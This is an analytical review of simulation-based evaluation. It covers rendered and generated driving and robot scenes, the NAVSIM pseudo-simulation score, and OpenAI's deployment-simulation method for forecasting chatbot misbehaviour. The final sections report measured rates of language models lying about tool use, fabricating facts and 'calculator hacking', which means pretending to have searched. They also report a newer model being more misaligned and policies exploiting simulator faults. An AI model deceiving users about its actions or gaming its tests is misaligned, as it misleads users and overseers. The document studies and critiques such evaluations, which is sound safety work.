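Testers can render displaced views in advance and score one plan from each, as in pseudo-simulation. The platforms in the table go further and let the policy drive. They run in a loop, like NVIDIA's 2016 simulator, but render each new view from the reconstructed scene instead of warping a recorded frame.

| Platform | What it keeps from the recording | What it adds |
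|---|---|---|
| UniSim | The street and its vehicles, as a radiance field | Changes to the vehicles and their movements |
| NeuroNCAP | nuScenes streets, rendered with NeuRAD | A vehicle that gets in the car's way |
| HUGSIM | The street and its vehicles, as Gaussians | Flat patches of road, scanned cars and new traffic |

UniSim was one of the first systems to use this approach. Its code isn't public, so outside researchers can't easily check how it fills gaps in a recording.

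NeuroNCAP focuses on emergencies, with 20 scenes in which another vehicle approaches from the side or front, or stops in the car's path. Zhou and colleagues, who built the rival HUGSIM, say that these vehicles have to be scripted by hand, that rendering is slower than real time, and that its quality drops away from the recorded path. Noguchi and Yamamoto (2025) used NeuroNCAP in *Pseudo-Expert Regularized Offline RL*, but had to add collision checks for pedestrians, barriers and road edges. In the original version, a policy could apparently pass by driving through a barrier to avoid the other vehicle.

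HUGSIM adds more unrecorded detail so that its scenes look right from more positions. It assumes that the road is flat over short distances, which keeps lane markings straight when the car leaves the recorded path. Recordings usually show only some sides of a vehicle, so HUGSIM inserts cars that were photographed from all sides. Some of these follow a standard model of normal driving, and others attack the car under test. Simulated traffic does not have to react, though. In the ordinary scenes of Lin and colleagues, other road users replayed their recorded movements at an adjusted speed.

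Those scenes revealed a failure that the original nuScenes scores had not shown. The network without cameras had beaten UniAD and VAD on distance from the human path, but it completed only 13% of its route on average, compared with 39% for UniAD and 50% for VAD. It did this badly even though Lin and colleagues had retrained it on simulated drives. It also had the best collision score of the nine policies compared, presumably because it seldom drove far enough to hit anything. A tester should therefore read collision rates together with progress.

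The experiment stopped whenever the car hit something, left the road or strayed too far from the recorded path. Like NVIDIA's resets, these stops make it impossible to measure how bad a failure would have been. Huang and colleagues are working on part of this problem by giving the Gaussians mass and friction, so that cars in an edited scene can collide and bounce off each other.

### Video models that continue the scene

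A generative video model takes recent frames and the next position of the car or robot, and generates the next frame without an explicit three-dimensional scene. The tested policy responds to that frame, its action determines the next position, and the cycle repeats. Researchers often call this kind of model a *world model*. It can generate surfaces that the camera never filmed, and other objects can in principle react to the policy. But each generated frame becomes an input for later ones, so small faults can build up in the video.

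In *Learning to Drive from a World Model*, Goff, Hogan and colleagues (2025) describe a video model from comma.ai, which develops driver-assistance software. They trained it on 400,000 one-minute recordings, or about 6,700 hours of driving. To stop faults from building up, they added noise to the earlier frames in 30% of the training examples, so the model learned to continue from imperfect frames.

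They then tested whether the video followed the car's movements. Over the first 25 steps of 1,500 simulated drives, they commanded a smooth drift of half a metre to one side. The generated video showed a drift in the correct direction, but smaller than commanded. A second network measured the drift from the images. On real video it misplaced lane lines by 0.16 m on average, so measurement error may explain part of the shortfall. If the video itself understates the drift, a policy that is leaving its lane will look better than it is.

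This model also receives one second of the recorded future, which Goff and colleagues call future anchoring. The generated scene has to end as the recording did, and in one example the model turns a traffic light green to make this happen. Anchoring helps in training, where the team wants to show the policy how to recover. It would be dangerous in a test, because the model might turn a red light green just as a policy was about to run it, and the test would miss the mistake. Crashes are also rare in recorded driving, so even a model without anchoring has few examples of serious mistakes to learn from.

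### Robots in a Veo simulator

*Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* directly compares generated video with real robot attempts. Choromanski, Devin and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind adapted Veo 2, a general video generator, to a robot with two arms. The model receives the first frame from each of four cameras and the robot's planned movements, but does not receive the outcome of the real attempt. It then generates what all four cameras would film.

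The team tested eight versions of a policy on five tasks, such as putting a bunch of grapes into one compartment of a box. They varied the objects and the wording of the instructions, including typing errors and other languages, to get 80 combinations. Each simulated attempt lasted eight seconds, and people judged from the video whether it had succeeded. Across all its experiments, the team ran more than 1,600 real trials for comparison.

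In familiar scenes, the simulator ranked the eight policies accurately, and its success rates had a strong linear correlation with the real ones. But the simulated rates were too low. To measure ranking errors, the team used the mean maximum rank violation:

MMRV = (1/n) Σᵢ maxⱼ |Rᵢ − Rⱼ| · [the simulator puts i and j in the wrong order].

R is the real success rate, and the bracket is 1 if the simulator ranks the two policies in the wrong order and 0 otherwise. If two policies succeed in 60% and 50% of real trials and the simulator reverses them, the MMRV is 0.10. Reversing two policies that are almost equally good therefore raises the MMRV very little. Neither MMRV nor correlation measures calibration, so a simulator that halved every success rate would still get a perfect MMRV of 0 and a correlation of 1.

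The team then used an image editor to change the first frame. They added a small or large soft toy as a distraction, changed the background, or replaced the object that the robot had to pick up with an unfamiliar one. They also built the same scenes on real tables. For the best policy, the simulator correctly predicted that toys would do the least harm and new objects the most. The MMRV was 0.06 and the correlation 0.86, though these figures are based on only a handful of conditions. This stage tested five policies, and all of them did so badly with new objects that it was hard to rank them.

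Some simulated failures also occurred on the real robot. In the video, the robot touched a human hand when told to grab a red block quickly, and when told to close a laptop, it shut the lid on a pair of scissors. The team repeated both scenes with real props and observed the same unsafe behaviour. However, a safe result in the video doesn't show that the robot is safe.

Choromanski and colleagues acknowledge that the simulator is weak at modeling contact, especially with small objects. In one video, a new object appears while the gripper is handling another. Faults like this may explain why the simulated success rates were too low, but a model could just as easily show a weak grip holding, which would make the rates too high. Eight seconds is also too short to test a long task in which an early mistake causes trouble a minute later.

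### The same driver trained in three ways

The comma.ai study doesn't test whether the video model predicts real success rates. It uses simulators to train a policy and then compares tests on recorded data with tests in which the policy drives. Goff and colleagues trained three versions of a policy that steers from camera images alone. All have a network that extracts features from the images and a second network that turns the last two seconds of features into an action. The versions differ in how this second network learned:

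- One learned *off-policy*, by imitating human drivers on recordings.
- One drove in a reprojection simulator, which estimates the depth of each pixel, moves the pixels to match the car's new position and fills the gaps.
- One drove in the learned world model.

The last two learned *on-policy*, from situations that their own steering had produced. The anchored model supplied the correct action at each moment by planning a path from the car's current position back to the recorded future. The team also simulated delayed steering and wind so that the policies would work in a real car.

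For the test on recorded data, the policies planned paths for 1,500 recordings held out from training. The team ran the closed-loop tests in MetaDrive, a conventional simulator with computer-generated roads. The policies started at slightly different positions and had to settle into a good position in the lane or complete a lane change.

| Measure | Trained on recordings | Trained in reprojection simulator | Trained in world model |
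|---|---|---|---|
| Path error on recorded data | 0.361 | 0.369 | 0.394 |
| Settled in the lane | 5 of 24 | 24 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| Completed the lane change | 8 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 19 of 20 |
| Share of time in use on the road | – | 27.6% | 29.9% |
| Share of distance in use on the road | – | 48.1% | 52.5% |

The policy that learned from recordings had the smallest error on recorded data but failed most of the driving tests. The world-model policy had a 9% larger error and passed all but one. Choosing by error on recorded data would therefore have selected the policy that drove worst. The difference in test results is much larger than chance could explain, although 44 simple scenarios in one simulator don't cover much of driving.

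MetaDrive was a sensible choice because neither of the on-policy versions had trained in it. Goff and colleagues report that policies exploit the faults of a reprojection simulator to predict the next action, much as NVIDIA's networks had done with warped images. To prevent this, which they call cheating or shortcut learning, they added noise to the image features during training. The noise limited the features to about 700 bits of information, leaving less room for subtle traces of the simulator. They report no comparison without the limit, so its effect is unclear. But a policy that depended on reprojection faults would probably have failed in MetaDrive, whose images don't have them.

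They list other limits of reprojection. Other drivers don't respond when the car swerves towards them, and reflections and headlights look wrong at night. The simulated car usually has to stay within 4 m of the recorded one. This especially limits braking and accelerating, because a car that slows down soon falls much further behind. The team expects world models to overcome these limits as the models grow.

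The company then released the two on-policy versions in openpilot, its driver-assistance system, and collected data from 500 users over about two months. The data covered 47,047 trips with the reprojection version and 40,026 with the world-model version. Drivers used the world-model version for a slightly larger share of their driving time and distance, although it had the larger error on recorded data. The company didn't include the version trained only on recordings in this comparison, so the road data don't confirm its failures in MetaDrive.

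The difference between the two released versions is hard to interpret. Goff and colleagues don't say that they assigned the versions at random, and drivers may switch the system off for reasons unrelated to steering, such as arriving in a town. Judging by the figures, cars also went about two and a half times as fast with the system on as with it off, so most of the driving with it on was probably on fast, open roads. A conventional system controlled the speed throughout. The data show that people found both policies useful for steering, but not how often either one made a dangerous mistake.

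## Choosing and weighting augmented driving situations

Letting a policy drive through rendered scenes is slow because each image can be rendered only after the policy's previous decision. A tester can instead render a set of displaced views in advance and reuse them for every policy. The tester then has to choose where to put the virtual cameras and how much weight to give each view, and poor choices cause placement error.

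Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues (2025) describe the most complete method of this kind in *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving*. They built it into the driving benchmark NAVSIM v2, whose public test set, navhard, contains 450 real scenes and 5,462 rendered views.

### Two stages of four seconds

In the first stage, the policy receives real camera images, the car's recent motion and a command to go left, straight or right. It plans a path for the next four seconds. A simulator then moves a model of the car along this path on a map, without running the policy again. Other vehicles react according to a simple car-following rule, while pedestrians repeat their recorded movements. The simulation gives a score s₁ and the car's final position.

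In the second stage, the policy receives several views rendered from around the place the human driver had reached after four seconds. It plans another four seconds from each view, and the simulator scores each plan. A plan's score counts more if its view is closer to where the policy's first plan ended. The weighted average of these scores is s₂, and the final score is s₁s₂.

The views lie four seconds ahead so that traffic has time to react to the car's new position and the car can have a plausible recent history, which most planners need as input.

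The policy's first plan affects how much each later view counts, but not what the view shows. NAVSIM's metrics page, *The Extended Predictive Driver Model Score (EPDMS)*, therefore still describes the setting as open-loop. This setting lets a computer process all the views at once, and lets developers enter the benchmark by submitting planned paths instead of their whole program.

NVIDIA's 2016 simulator warped recorded frames to test a network, and Codevilla and colleagues scored networks on displaced views in 2018. This earlier work is hard to reconcile with Cao and colleagues' claim that theirs is the first attempt to use such altered views mainly for evaluation. They cite the 2016 paper only for its training data. Their method does seem to be new in preparing the views in advance and weighting them by where the policy would have gone.

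### The grid and the filters

The possible starting positions form a grid around the expert's position. Sideways, they are 0.5 m apart and extend 2 m in each direction. Lengthwise, they are 5 m apart and cover every distance the car could reach in four seconds by braking or accelerating at up to 4 m/s². A car travelling at 10 m/s could stop after 12.5 m or cover 72 m, so its grid would have about a dozen rows of nine positions. The grid is the same for every tested policy.

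For each position, Cao and colleagues took a heading and a motion history from the closest match in a collection of human driving. They reconstructed each scene from a single drive with Gaussian splatting, which took one to two hours per scene, and rendered what the cameras would have filmed. Several filters then removed most of the candidates. Cao and colleagues discarded:

- scenes with lens flare, water drops on a camera or strong reflections, such as those on wet roads
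- reconstructions with a PSNR below 27 dB or an LPIPS above 0.22 (LPIPS uses a neural network to measure how different two images look)
- motion histories that differed from the expert's by more than 1 m/s in speed, 1 m/s² in acceleration or 20 degrees in heading
- starting positions where the car would already be colliding, off the road, facing oncoming traffic or running a red light
- rendered views with severe visible faults, which people removed by hand
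- scenes with fewer than five usable views left.

An average of 12 views per scene remained after filtering. The image-quality filters reduce realism error, but they also cause placement error because they remove scenes with low sun and wet roads, where a camera-based policy is more likely to fail. A good navhard score is therefore only weak evidence that a policy drives well in the rain.

The filter on motion histories keeps the car's state close to the expert's. If the expert was braking at 3 m/s² for a red light, the car brakes at 2 m/s² or more in every history in the set. In the nuScenes tests, planners could use the recorded speed as a clue to what the human driver had seen, and the filtered histories still contain some of that information.

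### The driving score

Each plan gets a score between 0 and 1, called the Extended Predictive Driver Model Score or EPDMS:

score = penalties × (5T + 5P + 2L + 2H + 2E)/16.

The penalties are four factors multiplied together, one each for at-fault collisions, leaving the road, driving against the traffic and running a red light. A serious violation sets its factor to 0, and some lesser ones set it to ½. T is 1 if the car always stays a safe time away from a collision. P is the car's progress as a share of what a reference planner could safely achieve. L stands for lane keeping, H for a smooth transition from the car's earlier motion and E for consistency with the previous plan.

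Suppose a policy commits no violations and makes 80% of the possible progress, but fails on lane keeping. Its score is (5 + 4 + 0 + 2 + 2)/16, or about 0.81. A serious collision in the first stage would make the whole result zero, however well the policy recovered in the second.

A car fails on lane keeping if it stays more than 0.5 m from the centre of its lane for over two seconds. The rule suits a car that starts in the middle of the lane, but in the displaced views the car starts up to 2 m from the expert's path. With the steering pattern described earlier, a car that takes four seconds to return is halfway back after two, so one that starts 1.5 m off centre would still be 0.75 m away and would fail. Like NVIDIA's two-second steering labels, this rule reflects a choice about how quickly a car should recover.

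The tested policy also gets full marks on any part of the score where the human expert driver gets zero. Cao and colleagues give the example of a green light recorded as red because a truck was hiding it. They acknowledge that this exemption can hide real failures, since human drivers make mistakes. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) explain in *CodeWAM* that the exemption applies only to the real scenes, because no human drove on from the displaced positions.

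Wei, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *When Shared Rollouts Fail in Defensive Driving Evaluation*, found that a faulty calculation in the simulator could make the exemption excuse every planner. With certain versions of the numerical software, the simulator sent cars kilometres off their planned paths, including the human driver's, so the human failed almost everywhere. In a test with only the first stage, a planner that drove straight ahead and ignored all other road users scored 79.6 out of 100, while the human driver scored 74.0. When Wei and colleagues bypassed the faulty calculation, the planner scored 13.3 and the human 88.9. They also rescored a published set of plans for the full two-stage test and got 41.74 with one set of software versions and 0 with another.

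### Weighting by distance

Let dᵢ be the distance between the starting point of view i and the point where the first plan ended. The view's weight before normalisation is

wᵢ = exp(−dᵢ²/2σ²),

and its share of the second-stage score is wᵢ divided by the sum of all the weights. Cao and colleagues set the variance σ² to 0.1 without giving a unit. According to Chen and colleagues, the released code uses 0.1 m², which means that σ is about 0.32 m.

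For example, there could be five views side by side, one at the expert's position and the others 0.5 m and 1 m to either side of it, and a plan that ends 0.1 m to the right.

| Position of the view | Distance from the endpoint | Weight before normalisation | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centre | 0.1 m | 0.951 | 0.600 |
| 0.5 m right | 0.4 m | 0.449 | 0.283 |
| 0.5 m left | 0.6 m | 0.165 | 0.104 |
| 1 m right | 0.9 m | 0.017 | 0.011 |
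| 1 m left | 1.1 m | 0.002 | 0.001 |

A policy that scores 1 from the first two positions and 0 from the rest would get a weighted score of 0.88. The weighting therefore works as intended for sideways shifts, because several nearby views contribute and a failure a metre away barely affects the score.

It works much worse lengthwise, where the views are 5 m apart. Suppose the expert drove steadily at 10 m/s and covered 40 m, while the policy slows down by 1 m/s² and covers 32 m. The nearest grid rows are at 30 m and 35 m. With one view in each row, the endpoint is 2 m ahead of the nearest view and 3 m behind the next. Their weights are e⁻²⁰, or about 2 × 10⁻⁹, and e⁻⁴⁵, or about 3 × 10⁻²⁰. Both are practically zero, but normalisation divides each by their sum, so the nearer view gets more than 99.999999% of the total weight.

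The final score is then the same as if the policy had ended up exactly at that view, even though the closest test case was 2 m away, more than six times σ. A full row of side views has the same problem, because the lengthwise distance cancels out and the total weight is divided among the views as in the table. The sum of the weights before normalisation would show the gap, and a tester could easily report it alongside the score. That sum is 1.59 in the table and about two billionths for the single view 2 m away.

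The weighting can also be unstable. Near the midpoint between two rows, moving the endpoint by 10 cm cuts the initially nearer row's share from 92% to 8%, so two almost identical plans can face quite different second-stage tests. Chen and colleagues add that if all the weights are so small that the computer rounds their sum to zero, the code counts every view equally. A policy that ends up very far from all the views therefore gets their plain average.

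Speed creates another mismatch, since the weights depend only on position. The policy in the example would arrive at 6 m/s, but the filter on motion histories admits only speeds within 1 m/s of the expert's 10 m/s, so the view at 30 m shows a car moving at 9 m/s or more. The policy is therefore tested from a speed it would already have avoided. This could make a cautious policy look worse than it is, because stopping from 9 m/s takes more than twice the distance as stopping from 6 m/s.

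### Agreement with a closed-loop simulator

Cao and colleagues checked their method against nuPlan, a simulator in which a planner drives for eight seconds and replans ten times a second. They compared the scores of 83 planners (37 rule-based and 46 learned), using 244 real scenes and 4,164 displaced starting states. The method's scores had a correlation of 0.89 with nuPlan's closed-loop scores, compared with 0.83 for a single stage (r² of about 0.8 and 0.7).

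The method also needs fewer planner calls. Across navhard as a whole, it averages 13 per scene, one for the real view and 12 for the displaced ones, while eight seconds in nuPlan take 80. The scenes in the comparison had about 17 displaced states each, so the correlation of 0.89 took about 18 calls per scene, a reduction of more than fourfold rather than sixfold. Fewer views might be enough, since the correlation stayed above 0.85 with only a quarter of them.

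Most of the improvement came from adding displaced positions, and less came from weighting them. The squared correlation was about 0.7 with one stage, 0.77 with a plain average over the displaced views and 0.80 with the Gaussian weights. Using only the five nearest views gave 0.75.

The team compared these options, several values of σ², and several ways of combining the two stages on the same planners and scenes used to calculate the final correlation of 0.89. They report no test on planners left out of that choice. The 0.89 is therefore the best of several results and probably too high. The overestimate is likely to be small because the alternatives differ so little, but the advantage of the weights over a plain average is also small. If the 83 planners were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the correlation would be about 0.83 to 0.93. But they are variants of five basic designs,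 so the uncertainty is larger.

The planners ranged from some that kept a constant speed to some of the best available for nuPlan. Almost any sensible test can separate planners this different, so a high correlation across the whole range doesn't mean that the test can rank two good planners correctly.

The result doesn't establish calibration either. Pseudo-simulation usually gave lower scores than nuPlan, which Cao and colleagues attribute to the extra difficulties pseudo-simulation introduces. The comparison also left out three measures that count on the leaderboard (traffic lights, lane keeping and the consistency of successive plans) because nuPlan doesn't support them in closed loop.

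Planners in nuPlan receive the true positions of roads and vehicles. None of the 83 planners used rendered images, so the correlation supports the choice of situations but not the images. The correlation is also between two simulators, and Cao and colleagues state that they have not shown one with real driving.

### Checking the rendered images

The test of the images used LTF, an established planner trained only on real camera images. LTF plans a path and also draws a map of the surrounding road, pavements and vehicles. The map score below is the percentage overlap between these mapped areas and the true ones.

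| Images | Map score | Driving score |
|---|---|---|
| Real, original position | 46.0 | 62.3 |
| Rendered, original position | 37.6 | 61.0 |
| Rendered, displaced position | 36.9 | 44.2 |

Rendering the original views made LTF's map clearly worse but lowered its driving score by only 1.3 points. Moving the camera then lowered the score by another 16.8 points, though it barely affected the map. Cao and colleagues conclude that LTF struggled mainly because it was in an unfamiliar position, and only slightly because of faults in the images.

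The leaderboard lends this some support. PDM-Closed, a rule-based planner that receives the true positions of everything around it, stayed on the road in 98.8% of first-stage plans and 90.6% of second-stage plans. It doesn't use images, so bad rendering can't explain the drop. LTF's rate fell by a similar amount, from 79.5% to 70.2%. But LTF's score for avoiding collisions fell much more than PDM-Closed's, from 96.2 to 77.7 compared with 94.4 to 90.5. LTF may be bad at recovering, or the displaced images may make other vehicles harder to see, and the scores aren't enough to tell which.

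Like Lin and colleagues, the team compared real and rendered images only at the original position. The team probably applied the PSNR and LPIPS limits to views along the recorded path, in which case those limits have the same weakness.

A planner can also do well on NAVSIM without seeing the current traffic, which is another reason for caution. In *Driving on Memory*, Löwens, Funke and Condurache (2026) replaced the camera input of DrivoR, a leading camera-based planner, with stored information from earlier drives past the same spot. These memories contain the layout of the road but not the vehicles that are there now. On the first version of NAVSIM, DrivoR scored 93.7 with its cameras, 72.9 without them and 91.1 with the memories. The version with memories also came close to the original on navhard.

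Löwens and colleagues explain this partly by the car's initial motion. In most cases where their planner stopped for a red light or a crossing, the car was already braking at the start, and the planner only had to keep braking over the next four seconds. It also drove more cautiously where traffic was usually dense. The same planner did much worse on two closed-loop benchmarks, Bench2Drive and RealEngine. If a driving score depends so little on what the cameras currently show, a small drop in score with rendered images is weak evidence that the images are good enough. The score of a planner that relied more on seeing other cars might drop far more than LTF's did.

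### The leaderboard

Cao and colleagues give a snapshot of the navhard leaderboard from March 2026. A selection follows, with all figures out of 100.

| Planner | Staying on the road, stage 1 | Staying on the road, stage 2 | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant velocity | 42.8 | 59.1 | 11.4 |
| LTF | 79.5 | 70.2 | 25.1 |
| SimScale | 99.1 | 94.2 | 53.2 |
| DrivoR | 98.2 | 91.6 | 54.5 |
| PDM-Closed | 98.8 | 90.6 | 56.6 |

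DrivoR, the best camera-based entry, scored only 2.1 points below PDM-Closed, a planner that is given the position of every object. PDM-Closed loses many of its points because its successive plans are inconsistent, so the small gap doesn't mean that DrivoR's perception is almost perfect. PDM-Closed passed the consistency test in only 36.0% of first-stage cases and 29.7% of second-stage cases.

Differences of a point or two between entries are hard to interpret. *Driving on Registers* (2026), which introduced DrivoR, adjusted the planner's internal weights on a validation set that overlaps with navhard. The benchmark's organisers had approved this, but it may have given DrivoR a small advantage.

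*SimScale* (2026) trains on views from almost the same grid as the test views, with sideways steps of 0.5 m up to 2 m, lengthwise steps of 5 m and headings within 20 degrees of the recording. The training views are also rendered with Gaussian splatting. In the March snapshot, SimScale had the best second-stage results for avoiding collisions and staying on the road. It may have learned to recover, as the training intended, or its results may reflect the similarity between the training and test views. NVIDIA's networks also looked good in the simulator when they had trained on the same distortions, and navhard has no equivalent of the check that exposed their weakness.

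Published scores are not always comparable. *GraphWorld* (2026) separately lists results from before and after a correction to the human-driver exemption. Cao and colleagues discourage developers from reporting scores they calculated themselves, since even a newer version of a software library can change the result. Many developers still do. For instance, Chen and colleagues report 50.6 for their planner, CodeWAM, which would put it below DrivoR and SimScale.

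Cao and colleagues also suggest replacing the rule-based traffic with learned traffic models or vehicles designed to cause trouble. In the second stage, the other vehicles follow the centre of their lanes exactly, so the test never includes a vehicle that swerves or cuts in.

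## Regenerating replies in recorded conversations

A chat model's input is text, so a tester can show a new model exactly what an older one saw, with no warping or rendering. The tester takes a recorded conversation, deletes the older model's last reply and has the new model write a replacement. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) did this with ChatGPT conversations at OpenAI to forecast how often new models would misbehave after release. They call the method deployment simulation.

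AI companies normally test a model before release with prompts they wrote or selected to provoke failures. Such prompts can show that a model is capable of a failure, but not how often it will fail in ordinary use. A random sample of real conversations can be used to estimate that rate, if people have similar conversations with the new model.

### From recorded prefix to forecast

The model awaiting release is the *candidate*. The testers proceed as follows:

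1. They sample user messages at random from the recent traffic of a model already in use. For each one, they keep the conversation up to and including that message and delete the rest. The part they keep is the prefix.
2. The candidate writes the next reply, in a setting as close to the real product as the testers can make it.
3. An automated auditor searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
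4. The testers add any new kinds to their list, write a grading prompt for each kind and freeze the prompts. A grader model labels the replies, and the share it labels as misbehaviour is the forecast.
5. After release, the same grader labels a sample of the candidate's real replies, and the testers compare the two rates.

The grader was GPT-5 Thinking, an earlier OpenAI model. To detect deception, it also read the candidate's *chain of thought*, the reasoning a model writes before it replies. Because the same grader produced both the forecast and the outcome, agreement between them doesn't prove either is correct. If the grader never detected a certain kind of lie, both rates would be zero and the forecast would look perfect.

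### What the old model leaves in the conversation

Suppose the sample contains the fourth user message of a conversation. The prefix then includes three replies by the old model. In deployment, the candidate would have written those replies, and the user would probably have responded differently. A candidate that often makes an early mistake and then defends it may pass this test, because its early mistakes are missing from the prefix. A candidate may also have to continue from a mistake by the old model that it would not have made.

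A prefix containing only the opening message avoids this problem. Even then, people may bring different questions to a new model, especially if it can do things the old one couldn't.

The conversation also stops after the new reply, so the user can't object to it, follow its advice or ask for more. The test can count harmful replies but can't show what would happen after them. Williams and colleagues report that simulating further turns did not meaningfully improve the accuracy of their rates in preliminary experiments. Those rates count single replies, so the finding is little evidence about harm that builds up over a long exchange.

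### The traffic and the timetable

The study covers about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. About 700,000 come from GPT-5.4 and about 200,000 each from GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, all in their "Thinking" versions. OpenAI included only users who let it use their data to improve its models. It excluded temporary chats, conversations with file attachments, and traffic from its own employees, ChatGPT Enterprise, its coding agent Codex and the API. The forecasts therefore don't apply, for example, to a company's use of the model on its own documents.

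Williams and colleagues forecast the rates of 20 kinds of misbehaviour in GPT-5.4. Eleven involve disallowed content, such as harassment or unsafe advice on self-harm. Most of the other nine involve deception or evasion, such as inventing the result of a web search.

The team registered its first forecasts on 6 March 2026, before the release. It then made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April, the day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. The April forecasts were therefore blind, but they came too late to inform a decision about the release. The team produced its figures for the earlier models retrospectively.

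### Predicting the direction of change

OpenAI most emphasises its result for large changes, where a rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next. The simulation predicted the direction of 12 of 13 such changes (92%), while OpenAI's Challenging Prompts, a set of real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave, predicted 7 (54%). The 13 changes come from three launches, and only four belong to GPT-5.4. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* repeated the percentages without mentioning the small number of cases.

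Much of the difference comes from extremism. No model produced extremist content in response to the Challenging Prompts, so that test gave a tie at every launch, and Williams and colleagues counted each tie as a wrong prediction. Without extremism, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of 9 of 10 large changes, and the Challenging Prompts correctly predicted 7. For changes of any size, the scores are 17 and 16 out of 24. The ties still reveal a weakness, since the Challenging Prompts did not indicate that extremist content would become more common. But in the other categories, there is little evidence that the simulation predicts direction better.

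### Predicting the rates

The table gives some of the GPT-5.4 results, in cases per 100,000 replies.

| Misbehaviour | Observed for GPT-5.2 | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Observed for GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Assisting violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
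| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

Some of these forecasts were very accurate. For example, lies about tools tripled, almost exactly as the simulation predicted. The worst forecast was for *calculator hacking*, in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as though it had searched for something. The simulation predicted a sharp fall, but the rate more than tripled and was 21 times as high as the forecast. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that errors of this size limit how far anyone can rely on the method in its current form.

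Across 60 forecasts for GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, the predicted and observed rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. This figure is less informative than it looks, because some kinds of misbehaviour are a hundred times as common as others and mostly stay that way. For the 20 GPT-5.4 categories, the correlation calculated from the published rates is about 0.88 for the forecasts and 0.87 for the assumption that every rate stayed at its GPT-5.2 level. The median error is a factor of about 1.5 with either method.

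The team had registered the hypothesis that its forecasts would beat this assumption of unchanged rates, but the results didn't support it (p = 0.66). The comparison used the negative log-likelihood, which penalises a forecast according to how improbable it made the observed number of cases. The simulation scored better in 11 of the 20 categories but slightly worse on average. This average depends mostly on common misbehaviour, and the bad forecast for fabricated facts worsened the simulation's score by more than its overall deficit.

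The simulation did better against rates estimated from the Challenging Prompts, outperforming them in six of nine categories (p = 0.047). These rates were a weak baseline, because each was estimated from a line fitted to only three earlier models. The team also corrected an error in the estimates after seeing the outcomes, so it doesn't treat the result as confirmed. The correction strengthened the baseline, so it didn't favor the simulation.

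Williams and colleagues point out that the simulation beat the assumption of unchanged rates in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of 1.5 or more. But this comparison covers only categories where assuming no change was bound to fail, and a tester cannot select those before a release, when only the forecast is available. Based on the published figures, the GPT-5.4 forecast differed from the GPT-5.2 rate by at least a factor of 1.5 in eight categories, and the real rate moved in the predicted direction in only five of them.

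### Prefix error and environment error

Once GPT-5.4 had its own traffic, the team could find out where the errors came from. It replayed GPT-5.4 on prefixes from GPT-5.4's own conversations and compared the results with the model's real replies. In the paper's notation, 5.4 → 5.2 means that GPT-5.4 replies to prefixes from GPT-5.2's traffic. If r stands for a rate of misbehaviour, then

r(5.4 → 5.2) / r(5.4) = [r(5.4 → 5.2) / r(5.4 → 5.4)] × [r(5.4 → 5.4) / r(5.4)].

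The left side is the forecast divided by the real rate. The first factor on the right is the *prefix error*, the effect of using conversations from the old model's deployment instead of the new one's. The second is the *environment error*, the effect of differences between the replay and the real product, such as a search tool that behaves differently.

Prefix error is a form of placement error and environment error is a form of realism error, so here too the two can partly cancel. Most of the largest errors came from the environment. With a perfect replay, the largest remaining error for GPT-5.4 would have been a factor of about 2.5. The forecast for calculator hacking was 21 times too low, so old prefixes can explain only a small part of the miss, and the replay itself must have made the behaviour at least eight times rarer than it was in the product. Williams and colleagues suspect the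 main cause was software that generated replies differently from the software behind ChatGPT, and they say they have since fixed this.

This is encouraging, since engineers can improve a replay but can't collect conversations with a model that no one has used yet. Still, a factor of 2.5 is larger than the actual change from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4 in 14 of the 20 categories. The estimate also comes from two similar models in the same product. A model with new tools or a very different manner could change its conversations much more, and Williams and colleagues warn against assuming that the method would work for such a model.

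Old prefixes also differ from new ones because school holidays and news events affect what people ask, and because OpenAI sometimes changes the standing instructions it gives a model. In the median category, misbehaviour varied more from week to week under one model than between successive models. The team sampled prefixes from a long period and later concluded that the most recent traffic might have been better.

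### Simulated tools for coding agents

Replaying a coding agent is much harder, because one reply can involve hundreds of actions, such as running a program or editing a file. The result of each action depends on the state of files and services at that moment, which testers can rarely restore in full. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems instead could cause the damage they want to forecast.

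Williams and colleagues therefore had another language model write what each tool would have returned. They tried this on about 120,000 recorded runs of Codex by OpenAI employees, choosing only from runs for which they had the complete state of the code. The tool simulator had four kinds of help:

- the original run, so that it could return the recorded result when the new model took the same action
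- a copy of the code as it was at the time, in which it could actually execute commands
- a database of tool calls from other conversations and the responses to them
- access to network services that allowed it to read but not to change anything.

They then gave a model based on GPT-5.4 pairs of runs with the same prefix, one real and one simulated, and asked it to pick the real one. The model chose the simulated run 11.6% of the time when the simulation had none of the extra help, and 49.5% of the time when it had all four kinds. Guessing would give 50%.

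A simulation can pass this test and still produce the wrong rates, because serious misbehaviour is rare. Suppose that one real run in 1,000 contains a serious violation and that the simulation never produces one but is otherwise perfect. Given one real run and one simulated run, even an ideal judge could pick the real one only 50.05% of the time, although the simulation predicts a violation rate of zero.

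The experiment shows that the test can detect little. The real runs came from GPT-5.4 and the simulated ones from GPT-5.5. According to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), GPT-5.5 was more misaligned in most categories, yet the judge could hardly tell the runs apart. The team had also refined the instructions for the simulator and the judge against each other over eight rounds, so a different judge might have found the simulated runs easier to spot.

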